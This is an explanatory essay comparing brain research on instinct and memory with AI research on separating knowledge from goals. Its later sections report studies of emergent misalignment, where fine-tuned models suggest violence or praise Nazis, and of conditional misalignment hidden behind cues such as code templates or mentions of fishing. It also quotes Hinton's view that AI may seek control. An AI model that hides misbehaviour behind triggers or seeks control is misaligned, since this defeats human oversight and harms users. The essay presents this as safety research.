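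In a more direct test of twelve regions, the researchers used light to reactivate cells that had been active in training, while the mouse sat in a box where it had never been shocked. In nine regions, this made the mouse freeze, as if it remembered the shock. It didn't cause freezing in the primary visual cortex, in the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, or in one part of the thalamus. Reactivating randomly chosen cells in the newly identified regions didn't cause freezing either. Activating cells in three regions together produced about as much freezing as natural recall, and adding a fourth didn't increase it.

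Two of the nine regions, a nucleus in the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain, belong to what the mixed view calls the steering subsystem. This is a difficulty for anyone who expects that subsystem to contain only fixed instincts. However, Roy and colleagues think the cells in the periaqueductal grey probably carry out the freezing. If so, they may only be responding to a memory stored elsewhere. A cell can also trigger recall without storing the memory itself.

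The map is weaker evidence for the integrated view than it first appears, because a single memory spread over a hundred regions could still use cells in each region that no other memory uses. Roy and colleagues mapped only one memory, so they couldn't measure how much two memories overlap. Although the memory was widely spread, silencing its cells in just the hippocampus or the amygdala reduced recall.

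*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger project by the International Brain Laboratory, in which twelve laboratories ran the same experiment to record brain activity during a decision. The 139 mice turned a small wheel to move a striped patch to the centre of a screen, and received water if they turned it the right way, which they did about 81% of the time. The laboratories recorded from 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas and could cleanly isolate about 76,000 of those neurons.

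The researchers could tell from activity in almost any brain area whether the mouse had just received its reward, and they could read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas they analysed. But only 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the patch was on, after the researchers allowed for the mouse's choice, compared with 4% whose activity was related to the choice the mouse was about to make.

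This looks like open access, with information about actions and rewards reaching most of the brain. But the mice licked up their water reward, and Meshulam and colleagues couldn't separate the value of the water from the movements of drinking it. During rewards, many areas showed a rhythm of about ten beats a second that closely matched the licking, so a good part of the apparent reward signal may come from tongue movements.

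The recordings are also weak evidence about storage, because they show which cells were active, not which ones the mouse needed. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out models in which only a few systems support a given behaviour, but that is too strong for a study that switched nothing off. They note that other researchers have silenced areas whose activity looked relevant and found little change in behaviour. In the shadow experiments, for example, silencing the higher visual cortex of an untrained mouse didn't affect whether it fled from something it saw.

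### Animals and children without a cortex

Silencing an area for a few seconds is a mild test of whether instincts need the learner. Some researchers have removed the whole cortex.

Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell (1976), in *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy*, removed the cerebral cortex from newborn kittens and watched them grow up. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately. Females mated and looked after their young. The cats found their way around by sight and touch, and two learned to tell visual patterns apart in a maze.

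Rats cope in similar ways. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reviews studies in which rats with almost no neocortex (the large outer part of the cortex) still fed, groomed, swam, fought and mated, though often at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Rats without a cortex also play. *Affect before diagnosis* describes a class in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked sixteen graduate students to watch two rats for half an hour and decide which one had lost its cortex at three days old. Twelve wrongly chose the normal rat, and they thought the other rat seemed more engaged and curious. If all sixteen had guessed independently, twelve or more would have been wrong only about 4% of the time.

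Drives, like behaviour, appear to survive the loss of the cortex. Rats without a cortex still find electrical stimulation of deep brain areas rewarding, according to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*. Cats without one can be more emotional than usual and fly into a rage at things a normal cat would barely notice. The cortex apparently normally restrains some instincts, much as trained mice hold back from escaping.

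All this favours the mixed view's claim that instincts can work without the learned part of the brain. But the animals also kept learning, so losing the cortex doesn't remove all ability to learn. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes rats that had lost 98.8% of their neocortex and took no more trials than normal rats to complete preliminary training for a food reward. According to *Space and Memory (Far) Beyond the Hippocampus*, rats without a cortex or hippocampus could learn complex routes if the experimenters prevented them from making errors. They could also learn that a signal meant something unpleasant was coming, a kind of learning that depends on the cerebellum and brainstem.

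The cerebellum is part of the learning subsystem, so the mixed view can accommodate these results, but they mean that nobody has tested an animal's instincts with the entire learning subsystem removed. The animals' age also matters. When a kitten loses its cortex at birth, the rest of its brain has a lifetime to adapt, so its behaviour may differ from what the same circuits would do in a normal cat.

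Some children are born with most or all of their cortex missing, a condition called *hydranencephaly*. *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) surveyed 108 carers of such children, about 90 of whom answered any given question. The carers reported emotion and familiarity far more often than language and deliberate action.

| Question about the child | Carers who answered yes |
|---|---|
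| Feels pain | 96% |
| Cries | 91% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| Recognises certain voices | 88% |
| Understands any specific words | 34% |
| Can make choices | 27% |
| Says any words and uses them meaningfully | 14% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part of the body that hurt | 9% |

Many carers gave examples, such as a child who smiled at familiar voices but not at strangers', and another who cried when strangers touched her. If the carers are right, these children have innate emotional reactions and have learned whom to direct them at, despite having very little cortex.

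The survey is weak evidence on its own. The carers volunteered through a support group, they love the children, and they may have read meaning into reflexes. The children also differ in how much cortex they have, and most have severe movement problems, which could explain why so few touch a part that hurts. Aleman and Merker wanted to know whether the children are conscious, and didn't design the questions to separate instinct from learning. Still, the reports of smiling and crying agree with Steiner's taste tests on babies with malformed forebrains, which didn't rely on carers' reports.

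### Switching an instinct on

If an instinct has its own circuit, turning on that circuit should produce the behaviour in an animal that has no other reason to do it. Experiments on the hypothalamus have shown this for several instincts.

In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to activate cells in one small part of the hypothalamus of male mice. The mice attacked females and castrated males, which they normally leave alone, and even an inflated glove. The same year, Yexica Aponte and colleagues activated a different group of hypothalamic cells in mice that had eaten their fill, and they began eating greedily within minutes, without training. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory described a third group, which is active when mice care for their young. Virgin males often attack pups, but activating these cells made them groom the pups instead. Destroying the cells impaired parental care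 in both sexes.

These results are some of the best evidence for the mixed view, particularly the last, because the researchers could both start and disrupt the behaviour by manipulating the same cells. That is nearly enough to call something a module. When the mouse attacked the glove, its urge to attack was real but no longer connected to a sensible target, as if the drive and the knowledge of what to attack came from different places.

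Even so, a behaviour that starts in a small group of cells needs much of the brain to carry it out. To care for a pup, a mouse has to see it, walk to it and handle it gently. Experience can also change the hypothalamus, as the long-term potentiation found there indicates.

People have similar circuits, though the evidence comes from rare patients. Besides the earlier cases of despair and shame, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* lists patients who became extremely generous or experienced déjà vu when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Déjà vu is a false feeling of remembering, so it is odd that a drive circuit would produce it. The current may have spread to nearby fibres that serve memory. If it didn't, steering and learning are less clearly separated in people than the theory suggests.

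### Instincts that decide what an animal learns

In the experiments so far, learning mostly restrains or redirects an instinct. Instincts can also shape learning from the start, and then either one is hard to understand without the other.

*Instinct and learning* (Shamash, 2020) describes how mice learn their way around an obstacle. Within twenty minutes of entering a new space, they could take efficient routes to shelter as if they had a map of it. Looking around didn't help them learn these routes. Mice have an innate tendency to run to the edges of obstacles, and a mouse started using a particular edge as a stopping point on the way elsewhere only after it had run to that edge. Shamash compares this to babbling, an innate behaviour through which babies learn to speak.

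The finding fits the mixed view, because the tendency to run to edges comes before the memory of a particular edge. But removing the tendency would also damage the learning that depends on it, which is a problem for the idea that instincts are parts that can be swapped with little effect on the rest. This problem is smaller in an adult, which has already learned its routes, than in a young animal.

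Monkeys that learn to fear snakes show a subtler kind of instinct. In experiments published in 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed videos of a terrified monkey to rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and weren't afraid of snakes. They edited the videos so that the same terror appeared to be a reaction to a toy snake in some and to artificial flowers in others. Monkeys that saw the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower version didn't become afraid of flowers.

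To check whether snakes are just easier to notice, Cook and Mineka used the same images in a task with food rewards, and the monkeys learned about flowers as quickly as about snakes. In earlier experiments, the pair had found the same contrast between a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, which makes it less likely that the monkeys' results with snakes and flowers arose because they already knew plants were harmless.

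Monkeys therefore inherit a readiness to learn a fear of snakes from other monkeys, not the fear itself. Nobody could discover this by watching an untrained monkey, which reacts calmly to a snake, or a trained one, whose fear looks like any other. The integrated view is right that the adult's fear comes from both this readiness and learning, and that no part of the *behaviour* is purely instinct. Experiments with videos and toy snakes can't show whether the readiness has its own circuit. It could be a separate detector for snake-like shapes or a bias spread through the monkey's general system for learning fear.

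The mice that did not learn to fear a darkening disc may be a simpler example of the same kind of readiness. If so, researchers could study it in mice, whose brain regions they can switch off one at a time.

### Whether people are an exception

Most of this evidence comes from rodents. Someone who holds the integrated view could accept all of it but reply that learning has taken over from instinct in people.

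The best support for that reply comes from adults who lose their cortex. Rats with almost no neocortex still feed, fight and mate. But Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, notes that massive damage to both sides of the cortex typically leaves a human adult in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but with no sign of awareness. Children born without a cortex seem to do better than adults who lose theirs, as we would expect if human instincts begin as separate circuits and come to depend on the cortex as a person grows up.

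Merker's explanation is roughly that many brainstem mechanisms in a normal adult receive signals from the cortex, so destroying the cortex disrupts them as well. In a child who never had a cortex, they develop without those signals. This partly supports the integrated view, because it means that the parts may become harder to separate with age. It doesn't mean that they have merged, since one part can depend on another and still be distinct from it.

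The comparison with rats is also unfair to people. Surgeons removed the rats' cortex and tried to spare everything else, but human adults usually lose theirs through injury or lack of oxygen, which can damage deeper areas too. A fair test would require surgically removing only a person's cortex, which nobody would do.

The human cases look much like the animal ones. In people with amnesia, some kinds of memory fail while others survive, as happens in rats with brain damage. Stimulating a patient's hypothalamus can cause an emotion unrelated to what is happening around them. The human cortex is far larger than a mouse's, but the cell atlases suggest that evolution enlarged it mainly by adding more of the same kinds of cells, which points to a difference in degree.

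The evidence is weakest for social drives such as the wish for respect, which are harder to study in mice than pain, hunger or fear of a looming shape. Children who can't speak can't report feeling slighted. A few patients have felt shame or generosity when their brains were stimulated, but that doesn't establish that those feelings have their own circuits. If people are an exception to the pattern in other animals, it is probably in motives like these, which depend on knowing what other people think.

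## Whether knowledge and goals can be separated in artificial neural networks

An engineer doesn't have to copy the brain, so the memory claim, that human-like intelligence needs holistic memory, needs its own test in machines. Current AI agents already count against the storage version of it. A typical agent in 2026 is a language model working in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and chooses again. It has three places to keep information:

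- The *weights* hold what the model learned in training, such as grammar, history and how to write code. They normally stay fixed once a company has released the model.
- The *context* is the text the model is working from at the moment, including the user's request and the results of earlier actions. It has limited room, and the model loses it when the task ends.
- *Outside files* are notes, documents and databases that the agent can search and often edit. They last from one task to the next, but they affect a decision only if the agent finds the right passage and copies it into its context.

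Any item in the context can affect any judgement, so the context is holistic memory in the access sense. The weights are closer to holistic in the storage sense, because many skills and facts share them. Files are separate in both senses. Someone can correct a customer's address in a file without affecting the agent's French, but the agent will keep using the old address if it never opens the file.

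Most of an agent's capability is in its weights, though, and a defender of the memory claim could say that this part has to be holistic.

### A lookup table for facts

Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested part of that idea by moving some of a model's knowledge into a separate table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, note that ordinary language models have no way to look anything up. A model given the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" needs about six layers of calculation to identify her. The early layers represent only the country Wales, and a later one represents a princess.

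The Engram design takes the last two or three word pieces the model has read and uses a fixed formula to turn them into row numbers in a huge table. It retrieves those rows and multiplies them by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the rest of the context. The gate matters because the table ignores capital letters, so "the Milky Way" and "the milky way she takes her coffee" lead to the same row. In the second case, the gate should be close to zero.

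To see whether this helps, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same text. Both had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion of them for each word piece. They were *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a small router sends each word piece to a few of many parallel blocks, or experts. The router had 55 experts to choose from in the Engram model and 72 in the other, and the weights saved went into the table.

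| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

Reasoning improved more than trivia recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table saving the early layers from reconstructing familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network free for harder work. The fifth layer of the Engram model resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the other model. But the table can't replace calculation. In smaller experiments, the model did best when the table got 20–25% of the spare weights, and worse when it got much more.

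They also switched the table off in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their former level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. Some of the damage may come from the disruption itself, because the rest of the network had never run without the table, but disruption alone wouldn't explain why factual scores fell so much further.

This is good evidence against the claim that human-like intelligence needs non-modular memory storage. A model can keep many of its facts in a separate place and reason better as a result. Those facts remain openly accessible, because whatever the model retrieves joins the context and can affect everything else. However, the table holds familiar phrases, and nobody has shown that it could hold a goal.

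### Two arguments for building AI in parts

In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) propose taking purpose out of the shared weights as well, using separate components for reasoning, purpose and memory. The purpose component, called the Identity, would determine what the reasoning component focuses on. It would direct the reasoning from the start, whereas companies now correct a model's conduct by training it further on human feedback. Engineers could also replace the Identity without changing the system's knowledge.

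Eponon and colleagues' main argument is about *systematicity*, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued in 1997 that neither neural networks nor symbolic programs guarantee this. Designers can add something that produces it, but then the addition explains the systematicity, not the network or program itself. Ptolemy similarly kept Venus near the Sun in the sky by adding an assumption that tied their motions together. Eponon and colleagues think their design does guarantee systematicity, because its reasoning component breaks a situation down into the rules that govern it and then generates everything those rules allow.

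But the guarantee depends on finding the right rules. A component that infers from "John loves Mary" that one person can love another will generate "Mary loves John", but nothing in the design stops it from inferring instead that John always comes first, in which case it won't. Aizawa's objection therefore seems to apply here too. The proposal has not been tested experimentally, and its evidence that language models can't combine simple skills comes largely from models that current ones have long surpassed. Eponon and colleagues concede that many useful systems lack systematicity and that their case rests on "an empirical bet".

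Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, divide the system differently. They object that a released model learns "essentially nothing" from its experience. Human experts choose its data, decide when it should imitate and when it should practise, and build a new version when the world changes. A toddler with a new toy makes such choices alone. Dupoux and colleagues argue that this should be a core capability of AI, and propose one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. A slower process modelled on evolution would set up the controller and the starting state of both learners.

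This is close to the mixed view, because something like evolution shapes how the animal learns before it learns anything. It also makes goal stability more urgent, because an agent that kept learning would lose the protection of fixed weights, which keep a released model's behavior from drifting through further training. The system that learns by acting also needs a reward, and Dupoux and colleagues admit that clear rewards are rarely available outside artificial tasks.

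### Emergent misalignment

In a conventionally trained language model, knowledge and behavior share weights. A 2025 finding suggested that this sharing makes behavior in one area hard to separate from behavior in others.

Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further. They used 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. About 20% of its answers to their eight main questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model suggested violence as a way to get cash, told users to electrocute themselves, praised Nazis and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

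A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

They also ran two comparisons, which Giordani (2025) summarises in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second result suggested that the model was responding to what the code implied about whoever wrote it, and not just to the code.

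Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that it isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and all eight kinds caused more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

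Wang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning, where the only feedback the model o3-mini received was a score that was higher for worse answers. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suggest that training drew on something the model already contained.

### A villain in the weights, or ordinary generalisation

To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most affected misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature's pattern to the activity of the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from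 the activity of misaligned models made them behave better.

They suggest that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice would make the model imitate villains more, because villains are likely to give bad advice, and the model would pick up their other habits too. Some of the reasoning models wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona" before they answered. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

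Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the persona account explains too little. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning examples in the model's representations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data. They averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the layer that gave the strongest correlation, so the correlation for individual questions is probably weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

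Li and colleagues then rewrote some training data without changing its content, turning medical advice into computer code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by about half on average. They also tested whether different kinds of bad training push a model in the same internal direction. The directions were very similar for bad medical and bad financial advice, but almost unrelated for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised its misalignment to 15.3%.

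The last argument is that models following an instruction to be evil don't show the link with distance. This is less convincing because the result is an average over four models that differed widely. In one of them, Olmo, the link was about as strong after an evil instruction as after fine-tuning.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a villainous character mainly in situations that resemble the training examples. In both, behavior spreads from one situation to another because the model represents them in overlapping ways. The same kind of overlap is why learning to like coffee raised the score for chocolate in the two-weight memory.

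### Bad conduct that waits for a cue

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model broadly misaligned, and more narrow fine-tuning may reverse this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. A model's tendency to write insecure code and its broader misalignment can evidently change by different amounts.

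Such repairs may be less complete than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers corrected for this, much of the quick recovery disappeared.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying problem. They trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the original questions, both as they were and with an instruction to write the answer inside a template that looked like Python code.

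| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would think these models were fine. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code left the same problem. In another test, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer when the researchers said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said it was a fishing trip. The educational comparison from the original study was similar, in that GPT-4.1 models trained on that data did misbehave if the question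 mentioned an educational purpose.

The models had therefore learned to separate good conduct from bad according to the situation. This kind of separation is poorly suited to keeping an agent's goals stable, because the agent's conduct depends on cues that its designers may not know about.

### How well the finding has held up

The largest replication so far shows the effect is real but very uneven. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the training data's subject.

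For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model deceived people in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Training on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect damage to its abilities, which fell by 6.7 percentage points. Qwen's shift may be small because the training method changed only part of its unusual design. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

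Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original cause of the misalignment, produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. This doesn't contradict the first result, because none of the eight models was GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the two that Betley and colleagues had found most susceptible. The insecure code still changed the models in other ways, including a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Of the pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Different kinds of bad behaviour therefore don't all appear together, as they might if every model had acquired the same malicious character.

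"Misalignment" may be too strong a word for some of this. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual tastes in art and on toilet humour, neither of which is malicious. The models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, compared with the 4.0% that another group had reported for insecure code. Some of the effect may come from training a model away from its usual style, whatever the new style is.

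The studies support a limited form of entanglement. In an ordinary language model, training that changes behavior in one area often changes it elsewhere, and nobody can yet predict exactly where. But the studies don't establish that goals are inseparable from knowledge. A model that starts recommending bank robbery retains its knowledge of banks, and turning down one internal feature can remove much of the harmful behavior while leaving the answers coherent. The tests also measure only what models write in reply to questions, not whether they pursue a goal over days of work. And nobody in the original experiment tried to keep what the model learned about code separate from the rest.

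### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Other researchers do try to confine what a network learns about a topic to one part of it. In normal training, each example produces a *gradient*, a list of how much to raise or lower every weight so that the model does better on that example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) blocks part of that list, so that examples on a chosen topic can change only a chosen group of weights. An engineer deletes that group after training.

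They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, using twenty words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "RNA". They measured *loss*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. Even after they trained the model on some virology text again, its loss was 0.182 higher than before on a set of dangerous biology texts and 0.032 higher on general educational text.

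Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called it *selective gradient masking*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and set aside a small part of each layer for biology. Training went as follows:

1. When the model read an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed.
2. When it read some of the articles on other topics, the reserved weights were off, so the rest of the network learned to manage without them.
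3. When it read anything else, all the weights could change.
4. At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

An alternative is to filter out biology articles before training, but this leaves the biology in articles on medicine or chemistry, and removing those too deprives the model of a lot of useful knowledge. At any given level of general ability, the masked model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. However, it learned everything else more slowly, as if it had about 5% less computing power.

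Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology. When a standard method had been used to suppress the knowledge in a finished model, 13 million word pieces of biology restored it. The masked model needed 92 million, the same as a model that had never read the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The knowledge was apparently gone from the masked model, whereas the standard method had only hidden it.

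The method also works when some labels are missing. In a second experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled (about 144 million word pieces), the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as a normal model would from 965,000 word pieces. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew, although the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

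These models are tiny by current standards, and a high loss on biology text doesn't prove that a model couldn't help somebody do something dangerous. Deleting knowledge from the weights also doesn't affect the other stores. For example, Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a user can paste the missing biology into the context.

Later projects apply the idea to larger or more flexible systems. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a core network with several removable modules, each for one kind of knowledge. The network's designers can choose how often a module's training examples also change the core. Changing the core more often makes the model better at the module's subject but makes the module harder to remove cleanly. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) puts hazardous knowledge in particular experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Authorised users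 get the full model, and the public gets a version without those experts.

All this counts against the strongest form of the AI claim. Neural networks mix everything together by default, but engineers can prevent much of the mixing with only modest drawbacks if they start during training.

### Why facts are easier to confine than goals

Gradient routing needs at least some reliable labels, and it is unclear what to label for a goal such as honesty. People can identify the articles that teach a model biology, but not the ones that teach it to be honest, because almost any conversation, including one about biology, can teach it something about honesty.

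It is also harder to check whether a goal has been removed than whether knowledge of biology has, because a biology test has right answers. The delivery robot that goes to red doors behaves like one that goes to customers until somebody paints a door green, and Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the usual tests unless a question mentioned fishing. So an engineer who deleted some weights and then saw good behaviour couldn't be sure that those weights had contained the bad disposition.

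Goals also depend on knowledge, whereas one body of facts needn't depend on another. An agent that aims to keep patients healthy has to know what health is. If deleting the biology weights removes that knowledge, the agent can't tell what to aim for, much as a chick's urge to follow its mother would be useless if it couldn't recognise her.

The most relevant attempt so far is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which applies the method to habits that a model picks up during reinforcement learning. The researchers freeze the original model and train small add-on parts, directing the unwanted behaviour into one that they can remove. Their reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion weights, whereas the earlier demonstration of this kind used a 273,000-weight network acting in a five-by-five grid. They also allowed for the realistic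 possibility that the monitor labelling bad behaviour consistently misses certain kinds of it.

This shows that the method isn't limited to facts. But removing an unwanted habit is different from giving an agent a separate drive. For a drive, the reserved part of the network has to stay in place and keep controlling the agent while everything around it changes. To test that, someone would have to train the rest of the network for a long time and check whether the agent still pursued the same goal, rather than delete a module.

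### What these networks can say about human memory

An artificial network can refute a claim about what intelligence requires. For example, a network that reasoned well with its facts in a separate store would disprove the claim that no system can, and Engram comes close to doing so. Networks also allow experiments that would be impossible in people, such as recording every weight, switching off one part completely, or training two copies that differ in a single respect. Dupoux and colleagues hope that AI systems will in this way give cognitive science precise models to test in its old debates about where human intelligence comes from.

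A network can't show that the brain works the same way. Without its table, Engram loses facts but keeps most of its reading ability. This resembles Henry Molaison's amnesia only loosely, because he kept much of what he had learned before his operation but lost the ability to form lasting memories of new facts and events. In that respect he was more like an ordinary language model without files, which has a great deal of knowledge and can follow a conversation but has no memory of it the next day. Neither similarity is evidence of a shared mechanism, since engineers built the table as a separate part and the hippocampus evolved.

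Emergent misalignment, in which one bad habit affects a model's whole character, is equally uncertain evidence for the integrated view of people. No person has ever learned from 6,000 examples of sabotage in a row with no other experience in between, and it is hard to say what such a person would be like.

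## AI designs that fix the drives and let the rest learn

If the mixed view is right about animals, engineers could try to copy them by fixing an agent's drives and letting the rest of it learn. Yann LeCun published the best-known plan of this kind while he was chief AI scientist at Meta.

### A cost that never changes

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do. The agent he proposed has five main parts:

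- *Perception* turns the readings of cameras and other sensors into a representation of the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts how that state would change if the agent took a given action.
- The *intrinsic cost* scores how bad a state is for the agent.
- The *critic* predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later.
- The *actor* proposes actions.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design in which every part learns except the intrinsic cost, which it calls "hard-wired and immutable". It gives damage to the agent as an example of what the intrinsic cost would register.

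To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the two cost parts score them. The actor then adjusts the actions to lower the total cost. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a kitchen robot has to take tea to someone, and a child is standing in the way.

| Plan | Energy used | Danger to the child | Later complaints, as the critic predicts them | Total cost |
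|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Go round the child | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The robot goes round. Its critic will change as it learns who minds cold tea, but experience won't change the intrinsic cost of endangering the child. LeCun wants that cost fixed because an agent that could adjust its own costs might drift into bad behaviour. He compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. In the mixed view, the steering subsystem plays the same role as the intrinsic cost.

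Planning every move is slow, so the design includes a shortcut. In slides for a talk that spring, LeCun (2022) explained that the agent can use its best plans as examples to train a quick policy, which then picks actions without any search. The fixed cost controls this policy only through training, because the policy doesn't use the cost when it acts. The delivery robot that learned to go to red doors shows how that can go wrong.

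### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's guardrails

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for something similar in August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wanted AI to have "maternal instincts" because he expects it to seek more control. He told Zhao (2025) that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

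LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea, "objective-driven AI". Designers would hard-wire such a system so that it could only pursue the objectives people gave it, within guardrails. He thought the essential guardrails were submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes simpler ones, such as not swinging an arm around near people, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife". According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun wrote that the guardrails would be "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans".

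The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggested. A mother keeps her baby safe because she wants to, whereas LeCun's AI would be safe because its designers had made it unable to act any other way. A mother also decides when her baby eats and sleeps, rather than submitting to it.

Both men seem to have kept to these positions in 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton complained in September that current AI systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being. He imagined a moderately intelligent AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and decides to get rid of people. He said a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that, but that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control to get things done.

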